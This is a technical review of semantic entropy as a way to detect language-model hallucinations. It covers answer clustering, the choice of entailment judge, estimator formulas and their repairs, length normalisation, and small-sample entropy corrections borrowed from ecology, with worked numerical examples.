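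- *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) has a language model judge pairs of answers and then applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A stray false link is then less likely to merge two groups.

If an answer had to match every member of a cluster to join it, the three dates would give an entropy of 0.64 nats in any order. The order would still determine which date shared a cluster with "1998".

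Hierarchical clustering groups answers without testing entailment. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and puts each answer in its own group. It then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are close enough to merge. *SINdex* (2025) gives an example in which this method finds three clusters and two-way entailment finds five. One reason is that "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the second answer doesn't mention Earth, so the NLI model doesn't classify it as entailing the first. Merging them is sensible because both name Saturn. But one example doesn't show that the method is generally better, and the result depends on how close two groups must be to merge.

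*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses hierarchical clustering, but counts an answer that falls between two clusters partly towards each. A borderline decision therefore has less effect than in the standard algorithm, where it moves the whole answer from one cluster to another.

### The cost of grouping

With a small NLI model, comparing the answers takes little time relative to generating them. Kuhn and colleagues note that one comparison took less time than generating a single token with their main model. There were also few clusters to compare each answer with. On TriviaQA, ten answers formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model's main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Ten answers in two clusters need between 9 and 17 pair tests, depending on the sizes of the clusters and the order of the answers.

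Comparisons take more compute when the judge is a general-purpose language model. The Australian example would then take 26 calls to that model, although each needs only a one-word reply. For large collections, *What and Whose Knowledge?* uses embeddings to find each claim's N nearest neighbours and tests entailment only with those. With 1,000 claims and ten neighbours each, this takes 20,000 entailment calls instead of about two million. Clustering by embeddings alone takes even less compute because the embedding model processes each answer only once.

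Farquhar and colleagues suggest that about five samples are plenty, and say that when few answers are sampled, the number of comparisons grows almost in proportion to the number of answers. They estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. That estimate fits five samples better than the ten used in the main tests of the *Nature* study, because generating ten answers already takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, before any comparisons.

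This overhead can cancel the savings when semantic entropy decides which questions to pass from a small model to a larger one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* gives the average cost per question as k + rγ, where k is the number of small-model samples, r is the share of questions passed on, and γ is the cost of a large-model answer relative to a small-model one. Sending every question straight to the large model costs γ. With ten samples, 56% of questions passed on and a large model 12 times as expensive, routing costs 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five samples, some settings cost between 9.8 and 11.6 units and were at least as accurate as the large model alone. The formula leaves out the entailment calls, so the real savings would be somewhat smaller.

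## How much depends on the entailment judge

Every matching rule uses the labels an entailment judge gives to pairs of answers, and the NLI models and prompted language models used as judges both make mistakes.

### How each kind of judge reads a pair

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as their NLI model. It turns each token of the combined string into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Because both answers are in the same string, the vector for "Canberra" in one can depend on "Sydney" in the other. A final layer produces three scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

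The entailment model generates no text, so checking entailment in each direction takes a single pass through a fairly small network. The model also outputs a probability for each label, which some of the looser matching rules need.

Farquhar and colleagues instead prompted GPT-3.5 to reply with one of the three labels. Their prompt contains no examples and doesn't define entailment, so the judge's strictness depends on which language model is used. That model may also become unavailable. McCabe and colleagues used the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini because GPT-3.5 was being retired.

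### What a wrong label does to the entropy

A judge can make two kinds of grouping error. In a false split, it fails to match two answers that mean the same thing, which usually raises the entropy and can cause a good answer to be flagged. In a false merge, it matches two answers that differ in meaning, which lowers the entropy and can hide a bad answer. The table shows both errors using the ten answers about Australia's capital, of which six say Canberra, two Sydney, one Melbourne and one New South Wales.

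| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 | |
| False split: the Canberra answers form two clusters | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.50 | +0.42 |
| False merge: the Sydney answers join Canberra | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| Both: half the Canberra answers join Sydney | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 | +0.08 |

Splitting a cluster raises the entropy by the cluster's share of the answers times the entropy of the pieces within it, here 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.42. Merging clusters lowers the entropy by the same formula, here 0.8 times the entropy of a 6-to-2 division, or 0.45. Errors in large clusters therefore matter most. In the last row, two errors nearly cancel, so a plausible entropy doesn't prove that the grouping is right.

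With a cut-off of 1.2 nats, the false split would make the system refuse a question that the model usually answers correctly. Suppose instead that the model had answered Sydney six times and Canberra twice. With a cut-off of 1.0 nats, the system would refuse the question if the grouping were correct, but the false merge would let the wrong answer through.

AUROC is less sensitive to such errors than the entropy itself, because it depends only on how questions rank by entropy. If a judge raised the entropy of every question by the same amount, AUROC wouldn't change. It falls when the errors are uneven, for example when a judge splits long correct answers more often than short wrong ones. A new judge can therefore make the old entropy cut-off useless while leaving AUROC almost unchanged.

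### How often judges agree with people

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa against 300 hand-labelled generations from each of their two datasets, all produced by a 13-billion-parameter OPT model. DeBERTa was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, though an appendix gives the CoQA figure as 95.3%.

These figures don't separate false splits from false merges, and they are easier to reach when most answers agree. On CoQA, ten answers formed 1.27 clusters on average when the model's main answer was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. If nine of ten answers mean the same thing, 36 of the 45 pairs match. A judge that labelled every pair as matching would be right 80% of the time while missing the one answer that differs.

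Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and helped detect errors well. For the short claims in their biography experiment, they chose DeBERTa, which gave a higher AUROC on their training data than the other judges. Choosing a judge by AUROC requires answers labelled as right or wrong, even though semantic entropy itself needs no labelled data.

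McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with human labels. With help from GPT-4-turbo, they wrote 131 questions that each have several correct short answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They sampled 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table gives results for the questions whose answers had more than one meaning. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which the method and the person agreed on whether the two answers belong together. Normalised mutual information measures how well one grouping predicts the other, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones.

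| Grouping method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTaV3, without the question | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, neighbours at a similarity of 0.95 or more | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, neighbours at 0.90 or more | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, neighbours at 0.85 or more | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The small NLI model matched the much larger language model on pairwise agreement but did worse on mutual information. Pairwise agreement gives the largest clusters the most weight, because they contain most of the pairs. McCabe and colleagues judged the two models roughly equal and used DeBERTaV3, a later version of DeBERTa, because it takes less compute. The embedding method did nearly as well at a strict threshold but much worse at a loose one, where it presumably merged answers with different meanings.

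All these agreement figures are below the 92.7% and 95.5% from 2023, but the questions here invite many different answers, and McCabe and colleagues scored finished clusters, where one misplaced answer affects every pair that includes it. The lower figures therefore don't mean that judges have become worse.

### Changing the judge while keeping the answers

The judge's agreement with people matters only if it helps semantic entropy give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The most direct way to measure how much the judge matters is to compute the scores twice from the same answers, using a different judge each time.

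*Anchor and Check* (2026) compares two ways of grouping answers on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Its main experiments count two answers as the same only if their text matches exactly after normalisation. Replacing this rule with a small NLI model lowered AUROC by 0.011 to 0.026 for every method that relied on agreement between answers. In an audit of 200 pairs that the NLI model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

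The NLI model did worse than exact string matching because the answers were short and factual. Such answers leave little room for rewording, so exact matching rarely splits answers that mean the same thing, and it hardly ever merges answers that differ. There were few false splits for the NLI model to fix, and it introduced false merges. The result would probably be different for full sentences, because two sampled sentences rarely match word for word even when the language model is certain.

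The change of judge altered the differences between methods by at most 0.004. A study that uses one judge throughout can therefore rank methods fairly reliably even if the judge is mediocre. Comparing AUROC figures from different studies is riskier, because their "semantic entropy" scores may come from quite different judges. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, uses RoBERTa, another NLI model trained on MultiNLI, because DeBERTa wasn't compatible with the software environment. A difference of 0.02 in AUROC between two studies could come from the judge alone.

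Larger losses appear when the answers don't resemble the judge's training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tests semantic entropy on function calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.75 with exact matching but 0.60 with DeBERTa, and the entailment comparisons added hours of processing. Two calls are equivalent if they invoke the same functions with equivalent arguments, and an NLI model trained on ordinary sentences wasn't trained to check that. The test covered one model and one data split, so the size of the loss may differ for others, but the explanation applies to structured output in general.

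Embeddings can also replace the NLI model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares embedding-based clusters with DeBERTa's across 20 combinations of model and dataset, and reports that the embedding version was competitive and often tied for best. But the clustering algorithm and its threshold now determine which answers count as the same, so the results still depend on both. *SINdex* reports AUROCs of 0.73, 0.80 and 0.81 for three clustering algorithms on TriviaQA answers from the same model. A similarity cut-off above 0.95 also lowered AUROC, because it put reworded answers in separate clusters.

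These results suggest that the choice of judge matters little for short trivia answers, provided the judge is reasonable, but matters a lot for text the judge wasn't built for. An operator who wants to switch to a cheaper judge can test the new one without knowing any correct answers, by rerunning the system with it on the same questions and counting how many flags stay the same. *Propaganda AI* uses this kind of check to compare GPT-4o-mini with three open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

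### Numbers and negation

Some pairs of answers share nearly all their wording but differ in meaning. In the Sotorasib example, the right and wrong answers, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, differ by one letter. Other pairs might differ only by two swapped digits in a year, a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, or an added "not". A judge that relies too heavily on shared wording will group such answers together. Embeddings are especially prone to this error because they compress each answer into a single vector before the comparison. An NLI model or a prompted language model processes the two answers together, so it can compare the differing words directly.

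Judges can also make the opposite mistake and separate answers that should be grouped together. In the *Nature* study, a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The judge put the year and the full date in separate clusters, and semantic entropy flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, though naive entropy did not. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an error because the exact day probably didn't matter to the question. Negation can also cause false splits, as when an NLI model failed to match "The answer is Saturn" with an answer that also ruled out Earth.

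Neither Kuhn and colleagues nor McCabe and colleagues report accuracy separately for numbers or negated answers. An overall accuracy above 90% is therefore weak evidence that the judge is reliable for someone whose questions are mostly about doses or dates. A few dozen hand-made pairs of such answers would be a better test.

### Medicine

Medical answers are also harder to group because different words can name the same thing. Paracetamol and acetaminophen, for instance, are the same drug, but nothing in the names shows it, so a judge without medical knowledge would put the two answers in separate groups.

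Jones (2025) tested semantic entropy on questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Although the clustering succeeded in only 30% of cases, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which is based on the average probability of an answer's tokens. On answers assessed by clinical experts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97.

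Semantic entropy can still rank questions usefully when the clusters are bad, as long as wrong answers still split into more clusters than right ones. If the judge puts almost every rewording in its own cluster, a question on which the model also changes its diagnosis will still tend to score higher than one on which it changes only the wording. But the entropy values will be much too high, so a threshold taken from another field would flag far too many answers.

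*Calibrated?* (2026), which examines how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion affect medical question answering, uses a language model to group all the answers to a question in one prompt. The prompt instructs the model to act as a medical examiner and group the answers by clinical meaning. This avoids comparing answers in pairs, and the model can use medical knowledge that an ordinary NLI model lacks.

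The instructions also put answers in the same group if they recommend the same class of drug. Suppose five answers name one statin and five name another. Their entropy is 0.69 nats when grouped by drug and 0 when grouped by class. Grouping by class is sensible if the question asks what kind of treatment to start, but not if it asks for a particular drug. *Calibrated?* argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one, and leaves large-scale checking by experts to future work. But the statin example shows that one reasonable grouping can indicate complete certainty where another indicates an even split, so the level of detail has to be fixed before anyone compares scores.

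### Languages other than English

MultiNLI is in English, so a judge trained only on it is a poor choice for answers in Hindi or Urdu. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, instead used LaBSE, an embedding model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever their language. They grouped two answers together if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeded 0.75, a threshold based on an evaluation by native speakers.

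The tests covered four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so the prompts specified which language to use. Without that instruction, a judge that can't compare answers across languages might put "Paris" and the same name in Bengali script in different groups.

The models' accuracy fell much more than semantic entropy's ability to rank their answers. On questions about capitals, average accuracy was 77% in English but about 28% in Bengali, while the AUROC of semantic entropy changed by about a fifth as much. The proportion was about a quarter for Hindi and Urdu, and about half for German, where accuracy fell least. Datta and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on the models' internal states, which outperformed semantic entropy in every language but need labelled examples.

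Because LaBSE was the only judge, these results describe the whole procedure and don't show how much of the remaining loss comes from grouping. The threshold of 0.75 also looks loose, since the embedding method McCabe and colleagues tested already did badly at 0.85. But they used a different embedding model, and the same similarity score can mean different things in different models. Changing the embedding model or the language therefore requires setting the threshold again.

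### Could the judge simply answer the question?

Semantic entropy may seem pointless if the judge has to be a powerful language model, since that model could answer the question itself or check the original model's answer.

Grouping answers usually takes much less knowledge than answering the question. A judge can tell that Canberra and Sydney are different cities without knowing which is Australia's capital. DeBERTa can't answer trivia questions, yet DeBERTaV3 agreed with a human annotator about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. The biography experiment in the *Nature* study tests this more directly. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, and a simple baseline was to ask GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Semantic entropy, computed from several new GPT-4 answers with DeBERTa as the judge, ranked the claims better. The useful information came from the variation in GPT-4's answers rather than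 from DeBERTa's knowledge of the people described.

The objection is stronger when two answers match only because of a fact about the world, as with the two names for paracetamol. The judge then needs some of the same knowledge as the model that answers. A strong judge's knowledge can also cause errors, because its input includes the question and it may group answers by whether it rates them as correct instead of by what they mean. One way to check for this is to test whether it matches two wordings of the same wrong answer as readily as two wordings of the right one.

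Newer evidence suggests that large models can often assess their own answers well enough to make sampling unnecessary. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared self-assessment with sampling on twelve models that answer questions about images. In P(true), the model sees its own answer and judges it "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" serves as its confidence. The best sampling method was kernel language entropy, a relative of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of hard clusters.

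| Model size (parameters) | AUROC of P(true) | AUROC of kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.66 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| 26 to 72 billion | 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

For the largest models, P(true) performed about as well as the sampling method on average and better on long answers (0.76 against 0.72). It needs two passes through the model, including the one that produces the answer, while the sampling method needs eleven. However, P(true) requires access to token probabilities, and a cut-off chosen for it carried over less well between benchmarks.

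The comparison also depends on the judge. Seifi and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare answers for all the sampling methods. On the largest models, these methods did less well relative to the others, perhaps partly because the 7-billion-parameter judge made mistakes on answers from models up to ten times its size. Regrouping the same stored answers with a stronger judge would show how much the judge contributed to the decline.

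## From clusters to an entropy value

After the judge sorts the answers, the next step is to estimate each cluster's probability. In principle, this is the sum of p(s | x) over all strings s that express the cluster's meaning. The probabilities can be added because the model gives only one string per draw. Ten samples contain only a few of the possible wordings, so *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats the sum over the distinct sampled strings as a lower bound on the probability of the meaning.

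### Three estimators

The 2023 estimator of Kuhn and colleagues averages the negative log probabilities of the K clusters found in the sample:

SE ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(Cᵢ | x)

In the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues first rescale the observed clusters so that their probabilities sum to 1, and then take the Shannon entropy:

P(Cᵢ) = p(Cᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(Cⱼ | x)

SE ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

Discrete semantic entropy uses the same entropy formula but sets P(Cᵢ) = nᵢ/M, where nᵢ is the number of the M sampled answers that fall in cluster i, so it needs no token probabilities. Some papers use another name, such as "cluster-assignment entropy" in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026).

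In the Paris example, the two clusters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If nine of ten samples fall in the first cluster, the *Nature* version and the discrete version both give the true entropy, 0.33 nats, while the 2023 version gives 1.20 nats.

### The 2023 formula and its repair

The negative logs of the cluster probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.105 and 2.303. Entropy weights each negative log by its cluster's probability, whereas the 2023 formula weights both equally, so a meaning that appears in one of ten answers counts as much as the meaning shared by the other nine.

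When two clusters share all the probability, this reverses the ranking of questions. An even split scores 0.69, the lowest the formula can give for two such clusters, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores 2.31, although its true entropy is 0.06.

Kuhn and colleagues called their formula an unbiased estimator. Aichberger and colleagues showed that this holds only if the clusters in the average are drawn according to their probability. Drawing an answer and noting its cluster satisfies that condition, so averaging over the ten answers would have been correct. Nine terms of 0.105 and one of 2.303 average 0.33. But Aichberger and colleagues found that the 2023 code averaged over the distinct clusters, with one term for each. More samples don't fix this, because even with exact cluster probabilities, the code's average in this example would have a mean of 0.82 over repeated batches of ten answers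 and would approach 1.20 as the batches grow.

Their correction weights each cluster by its estimated probability. The table compares the two formulas using ten plainly sampled answers per question, across four OPT models.

| Dataset | AUROC, 2023 formula | AUROC, repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| CoQA | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.84 |

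The corrected formula did better than the old one for every model on every dataset, but by less than 0.03 on CoQA and TriviaQA. The old formula probably did nearly as well on those two because its score still tends to rise when the sample contains several improbable meanings. On TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences, the old formula did no better than guessing.

The repaired formula in these tests differs slightly from the *Nature* version. Aichberger and colleagues used rescaled probabilities outside the logarithm and raw ones inside it, because this worked better. The result equals the *Nature* entropy minus ln Z, where Z is the total raw probability of the observed clusters. If two clusters have raw probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, the *Nature* version gives 0.33 and this one gives 1.02. The extra 0.69 is −ln 0.5, added because the observed clusters cover only half of the total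 probability.

In a blog post about the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues say that their new formula gave "much better results" in practice, although mathematically it should have the same expected value as the old one. That equality holds if the old formula averages over draws, but not if it averages over distinct clusters, as printed in the 2023 paper. Farquhar and colleagues also fixed subtle bugs related to tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, and say the bugs had made the 2023 results much worse. Comparing the two papers' results therefore can't isolate the effect of the formula, whereas the table above comes from a single study.

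### Counting repeated answers

The formulas don't specify whether a string sampled five times should add its probability once or five times. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, give an example where the choice matters a great deal. They asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia five times, with a probability of 0.58, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each, with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.12. All ten values add up to 3.25, so the cluster totals would have to be rescaled before they could be used as probabilities.

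| Weight of each cluster | Saudi Arabia's share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sampled answer adds its probability | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Every distinct string adds its probability once | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| Share of samples | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Vipulanandan and colleagues use the first row, which adds a string's probability each time the string is sampled. A string with probability p appears about Mp times in M samples, so its weight is proportional to p². This gives common answers too much weight and makes the model look more certain than it is. The second row follows the definition of a cluster probability, which includes each distinct string once. Here the probabilities of the distinct strings sum to 0.94, leaving 0.06 for answers that were not sampled.

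### Length normalisation

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 3 tokens has a probability of 0.73 and one of 12 tokens 0.28. Length normalisation replaces the total log-probability with its average per token:

p̄(s | x) = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ ln p(sᵢ | s₍<i₎, x) )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. The two values already sum to 1.8, which is another reason the *Nature* estimator has to rescale.

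Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They consider this roughly true in some settings but not in others. On TriviaQA, for example, the reference answers are short, so a long answer may be a sign of doubt. Both Oxford papers say that length normalisation has had some success in experiments but little theoretical justification.

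The chain rule of entropy gives a reason to doubt length normalisation. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the entropy of a whole string is the sum of the expected entropies at each step, not their mean. Dividing by length hides how much more uncertainty accumulates over a long uncertain answer than over a short one. The paper makes this argument about average token entropy, but it also applies to length-normalised string probabilities.

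Length normalisation can also hide uncertainty about a single word. Suppose a 12-token sentence contains 11 tokens that are certain and a city name with a probability of 0.3. The sentence has a probability of 0.3, but its normalised value is 0.90. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.6 stays at 0.6. Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives the less likely answer 60% of the weight.

Normalisation flattens the distribution even when answers are equally long. It raises the probability of an N-token answer to the power 1/N, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of N to whole strings. Two 12-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.99 and 0.83. If each answer is counted once, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, almost the value for an even split. Counting repeats removes most of this effect in this example. With nine copies of the first answer and one of the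 second, the entropy is 0.29. When normalised values are all close to 1, adding them up is nearly the same as counting answers.

Lamb and colleagues define cluster weights both as sums and as means of normalised likelihoods. The mean does not reflect how many answers a cluster contains, so it lacks this correction.

Length normalisation had mixed effects in the experiments of Aichberger and colleagues. It raised the AUROC of string entropy by 0.02 to 0.03 on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, but lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and by 0.04 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA. String entropy doesn't use clusters, so these figures only suggest how length normalisation would affect semantic entropy.

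### Probability outside the observed clusters

Rescaling discards the total probability of the observed clusters. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) argues that this can make a model appear confident in a meaning when it isn't. For example, if the sampled strings give two clusters raw probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, rescaling turns them into 0.8 and 0.2. The paper instead keeps the raw probabilities and drops clusters with a probability of 0.1 or less.

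A low raw total, however, can mean either that the model spreads its probability over many meanings or that it concentrates it on one meaning that can be phrased in thousands of ways. Raw totals therefore work better for short answers, where a few strings can cover most of the probability, than for full sentences.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, avoids some of this ambiguity by fixing the possible meanings in advance. A map assigns each phrase to one of these declared meanings or to an extra category called "unexpressed". In a medical example, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15. Both map to the urgent meaning, which therefore gets 0.60. Routine follow-up gets 0.25, insufficient information gets 0.10, and 0.05 is unexpressed. Dixon rescales the probabilities of the three declared meanings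 and reports the unexpressed 0.05 separately.

The missing part matters because rescaling amplifies errors. Let e be the combined error from assigning phrases to the wrong state and from miscalculating their probabilities, and let m be a lower limit on the total probability covered by the declared states. Dixon proves that the rescaled probabilities are off by at most 2e/m in total, provided e is smaller than m. An error of 0.03 gives a bound of 0.075 when coverage is at least 0.80, but 0.30 when coverage may be as low as 0.20. A system can therefore refuse to use an estimate when coverage is too low.

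Dixon also tested whether such probabilities match what the evidence supports. In simulated cases with three states, where the correct probabilities were known, the entropy of the model's raw phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the correct entropy. After calibration on other cases, the correlation was 0.74. The tests used two small OpenAI models. Dixon measured uncertainty in the evidence rather than the correctness of answers, so the results don't refute semantic entropy as a way to rank questions by risk of error. Dixon's method requires someone to list the meanings beforehand, which is feasible for triage categories but not for open questions.

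### Other ways to summarise the clusters

Shannon entropy is one of several ways to turn cluster probabilities into a single number. The Rényi entropies are a family of measures with a setting α, called the order:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ pᵢ^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. At α = 0 it is the logarithm of the number of clusters. At α = 2 it is −ln Σ pᵢ², the quadratic Rényi entropy. This is also called collision entropy, because Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two independent draws land in the same cluster. For the ten answers about Australia's capital, that chance is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so the entropy is −ln 0.42 ≈ 0.87 nats.

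| Cluster sizes | Number of clusters | Discrete semantic entropy | Quadratic Rényi entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The plain count gives a stray answer as much influence as a meaning that half the samples share. Quadratic Rényi entropy depends mostly on the largest clusters, and Shannon entropy lies between the two. The last two rows show that the choice of measure can change which question ranks as more uncertain. Shannon entropy is higher for the question with three stray answers than for the one with an even split, while quadratic Rényi entropy is slightly higher for the even split. The quadratic Rényi ordering may suit a user who cares mainly about whether the leading answer has a serious rival.

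The number of clusters alone works fairly well as a measure of uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for it on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, at 0.66 compared with 0.77. They calculated semantic entropy with the flawed 2023 formula, so its real advantage over counting may be larger.

Vipulanandan and colleagues found that Shannon entropy had a slightly better AUROC than quadratic Rényi entropy. They still used the Rényi version, mainly because it fits the mathematics of their method for measuring how stable the string probabilities are.

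### Likelihoods or counts

Counts work with any model that returns text. Farquhar and colleagues used them for GPT-4 because it did not provide output probabilities at the time, though it later did. On the open models in the *Nature* study, they could compute both versions, and the discrete version performed about as well as the one using probabilities. Length normalisation may partly explain this, since it brings the weights of individual answers closer together.

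In theory, likelihoods provide more information per answer than counts do. Aichberger and colleagues illustrate this with four strings that have probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45, the first two in one cluster and the last two in another. Over 200 simulated runs, the likelihood-weighted estimate of the cluster probabilities was more biased than counting when there were few samples, but its variance fell much faster. Once all four strings have appeared, the likelihood-weighted estimate is exact, while the count-based estimate still fluctuates. Real models can produce far too many strings for a sample to include them all. Aichberger and colleagues therefore recommend likelihood weights only when the sample includes strings with very high probability.

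Farquhar and colleagues state that the discrete estimate converges to the likelihood-based one as the number of samples grows. This is true if the likelihood-based estimate uses raw string probabilities and counts each distinct string once. With length normalisation, the two estimates generally converge to different values, because the normalised weights don't match how often the model produces each answer.

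Likelihoods may also be less stable. Vipulanandan and colleagues argue that small changes to a model can shift its string probabilities considerably. A common example is quantisation, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Their method borrows from quantum physics to estimate how sensitive each string probability is to a small disturbance. It then adjusts the sensitive ones towards higher entropy and leaves the stable ones nearly unchanged. In the oil example, this lowers Saudi Arabia's share from 0.89 to 0.86.

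Across 116 experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the adjusted score usually beat the alternatives, including both the likelihood-based and discrete forms of semantic entropy. The tests also suggest that quantisation is a modest problem for ranking questions. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4 lowered AUROC slightly and left the order of the methods largely unchanged. Small shifts in probability can leave the counts nearly the same, since most sampled answers don't change, but a larger change to the model alters the samples too.

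Counts and string probabilities can also be combined. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* starts from counts but rules out any cluster probability below the total probability of the distinct strings already found in that cluster. In the oil example, the count gives an estimate of 0.50 for Saudi Arabia, but the string alone has a probability of 0.58, so the estimate must be too low. The paper describes this constraint as key to its good results.

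Such a combination uses the data well when answers are short and the model's token probabilities are available. When answers are sentences, any single wording has a low probability, so the lower bound is usually too low to be useful and the discrete version is the simpler choice.

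## Estimating entropy from few samples

Discrete semantic entropy is a plug-in estimate, because it treats each meaning's share of the sampled answers as its true probability. With ten answers, the estimate is too low on average, mainly because it assigns zero probability to any meaning that isn't in the sample. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 is missing from 35% of samples of ten, and its probability is then divided among the meanings that did appear.

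Chance lowers the estimate even when every meaning appears in the sample. Two equally likely meanings have an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two meanings. Ten answers split 5 to 5 only about a quarter of the time, and every other split gives a lower estimate, so the errors don't cancel out.

To show how soon meanings go missing, McCabe and colleagues assume a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With S possible meanings, the one ranked r has the probability

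p(r) = 1 / (r × h(S)), where h(S) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/S

With four meanings, the rarest has a probability of 0.12, so it appears 1.2 times on average in ten samples. With five, the rarest has a probability of 0.088 and appears 0.88 times on average. McCabe and colleagues conclude that ten samples are expected to miss at least one meaning once there are more than four. Adding up every meaning's chance of being absent gives the same cut-off, since the expected number of missed meanings is 0.52 with four meanings and 1.01 with five.

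Using string probabilities instead of counts doesn't solve the problem. McCabe and colleagues found that the likelihood-based estimator from the *Nature* study underestimated entropy by almost as much as the count-based one. Its rescaling step also leaves no probability for meanings that weren't sampled.

### Corrections from ecology

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the diversity of a habitat from a small catch, and their corrections work for meanings as well as species. The Good–Turing method estimates coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to meanings already seen:

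C = 1 − f₁/n

Here n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of clusters that contain only one answer. The estimate is based on setting aside each answer in turn and checking whether its meaning appears among the others. In the Australian example, with clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, only the Melbourne and New South Wales answers have no match among the other nine. That is two answers in ten, so unseen meanings probably account for about 0.2 of the probability, and C = 0.8.

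Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.8 gives an estimated total of five. This assumes that unseen meanings are, on average, as likely as seen ones. Unseen meanings are usually rarer, so the true number is more likely to be above five than below.

The Chao–Shen estimator uses the coverage to correct the entropy, where p̂ᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i:

H = −Σ C p̂ᵢ ln(C p̂ᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C p̂ᵢ)ⁿ)

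The estimator first multiplies each share by C, which turns 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that probability appears in the sample. With ten answers, a meaning of probability 0.08 has a 0.57 chance of appearing, so each one that does appear counts as about 1.8 meanings, to make up for those that don't. The four contributions become 0.353, 0.355, 0.357 and 0.357, and the entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.42 nats.

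| Cluster sizes | Coverage | Plug-in entropy (nats) | Chao–Shen entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5, 5 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
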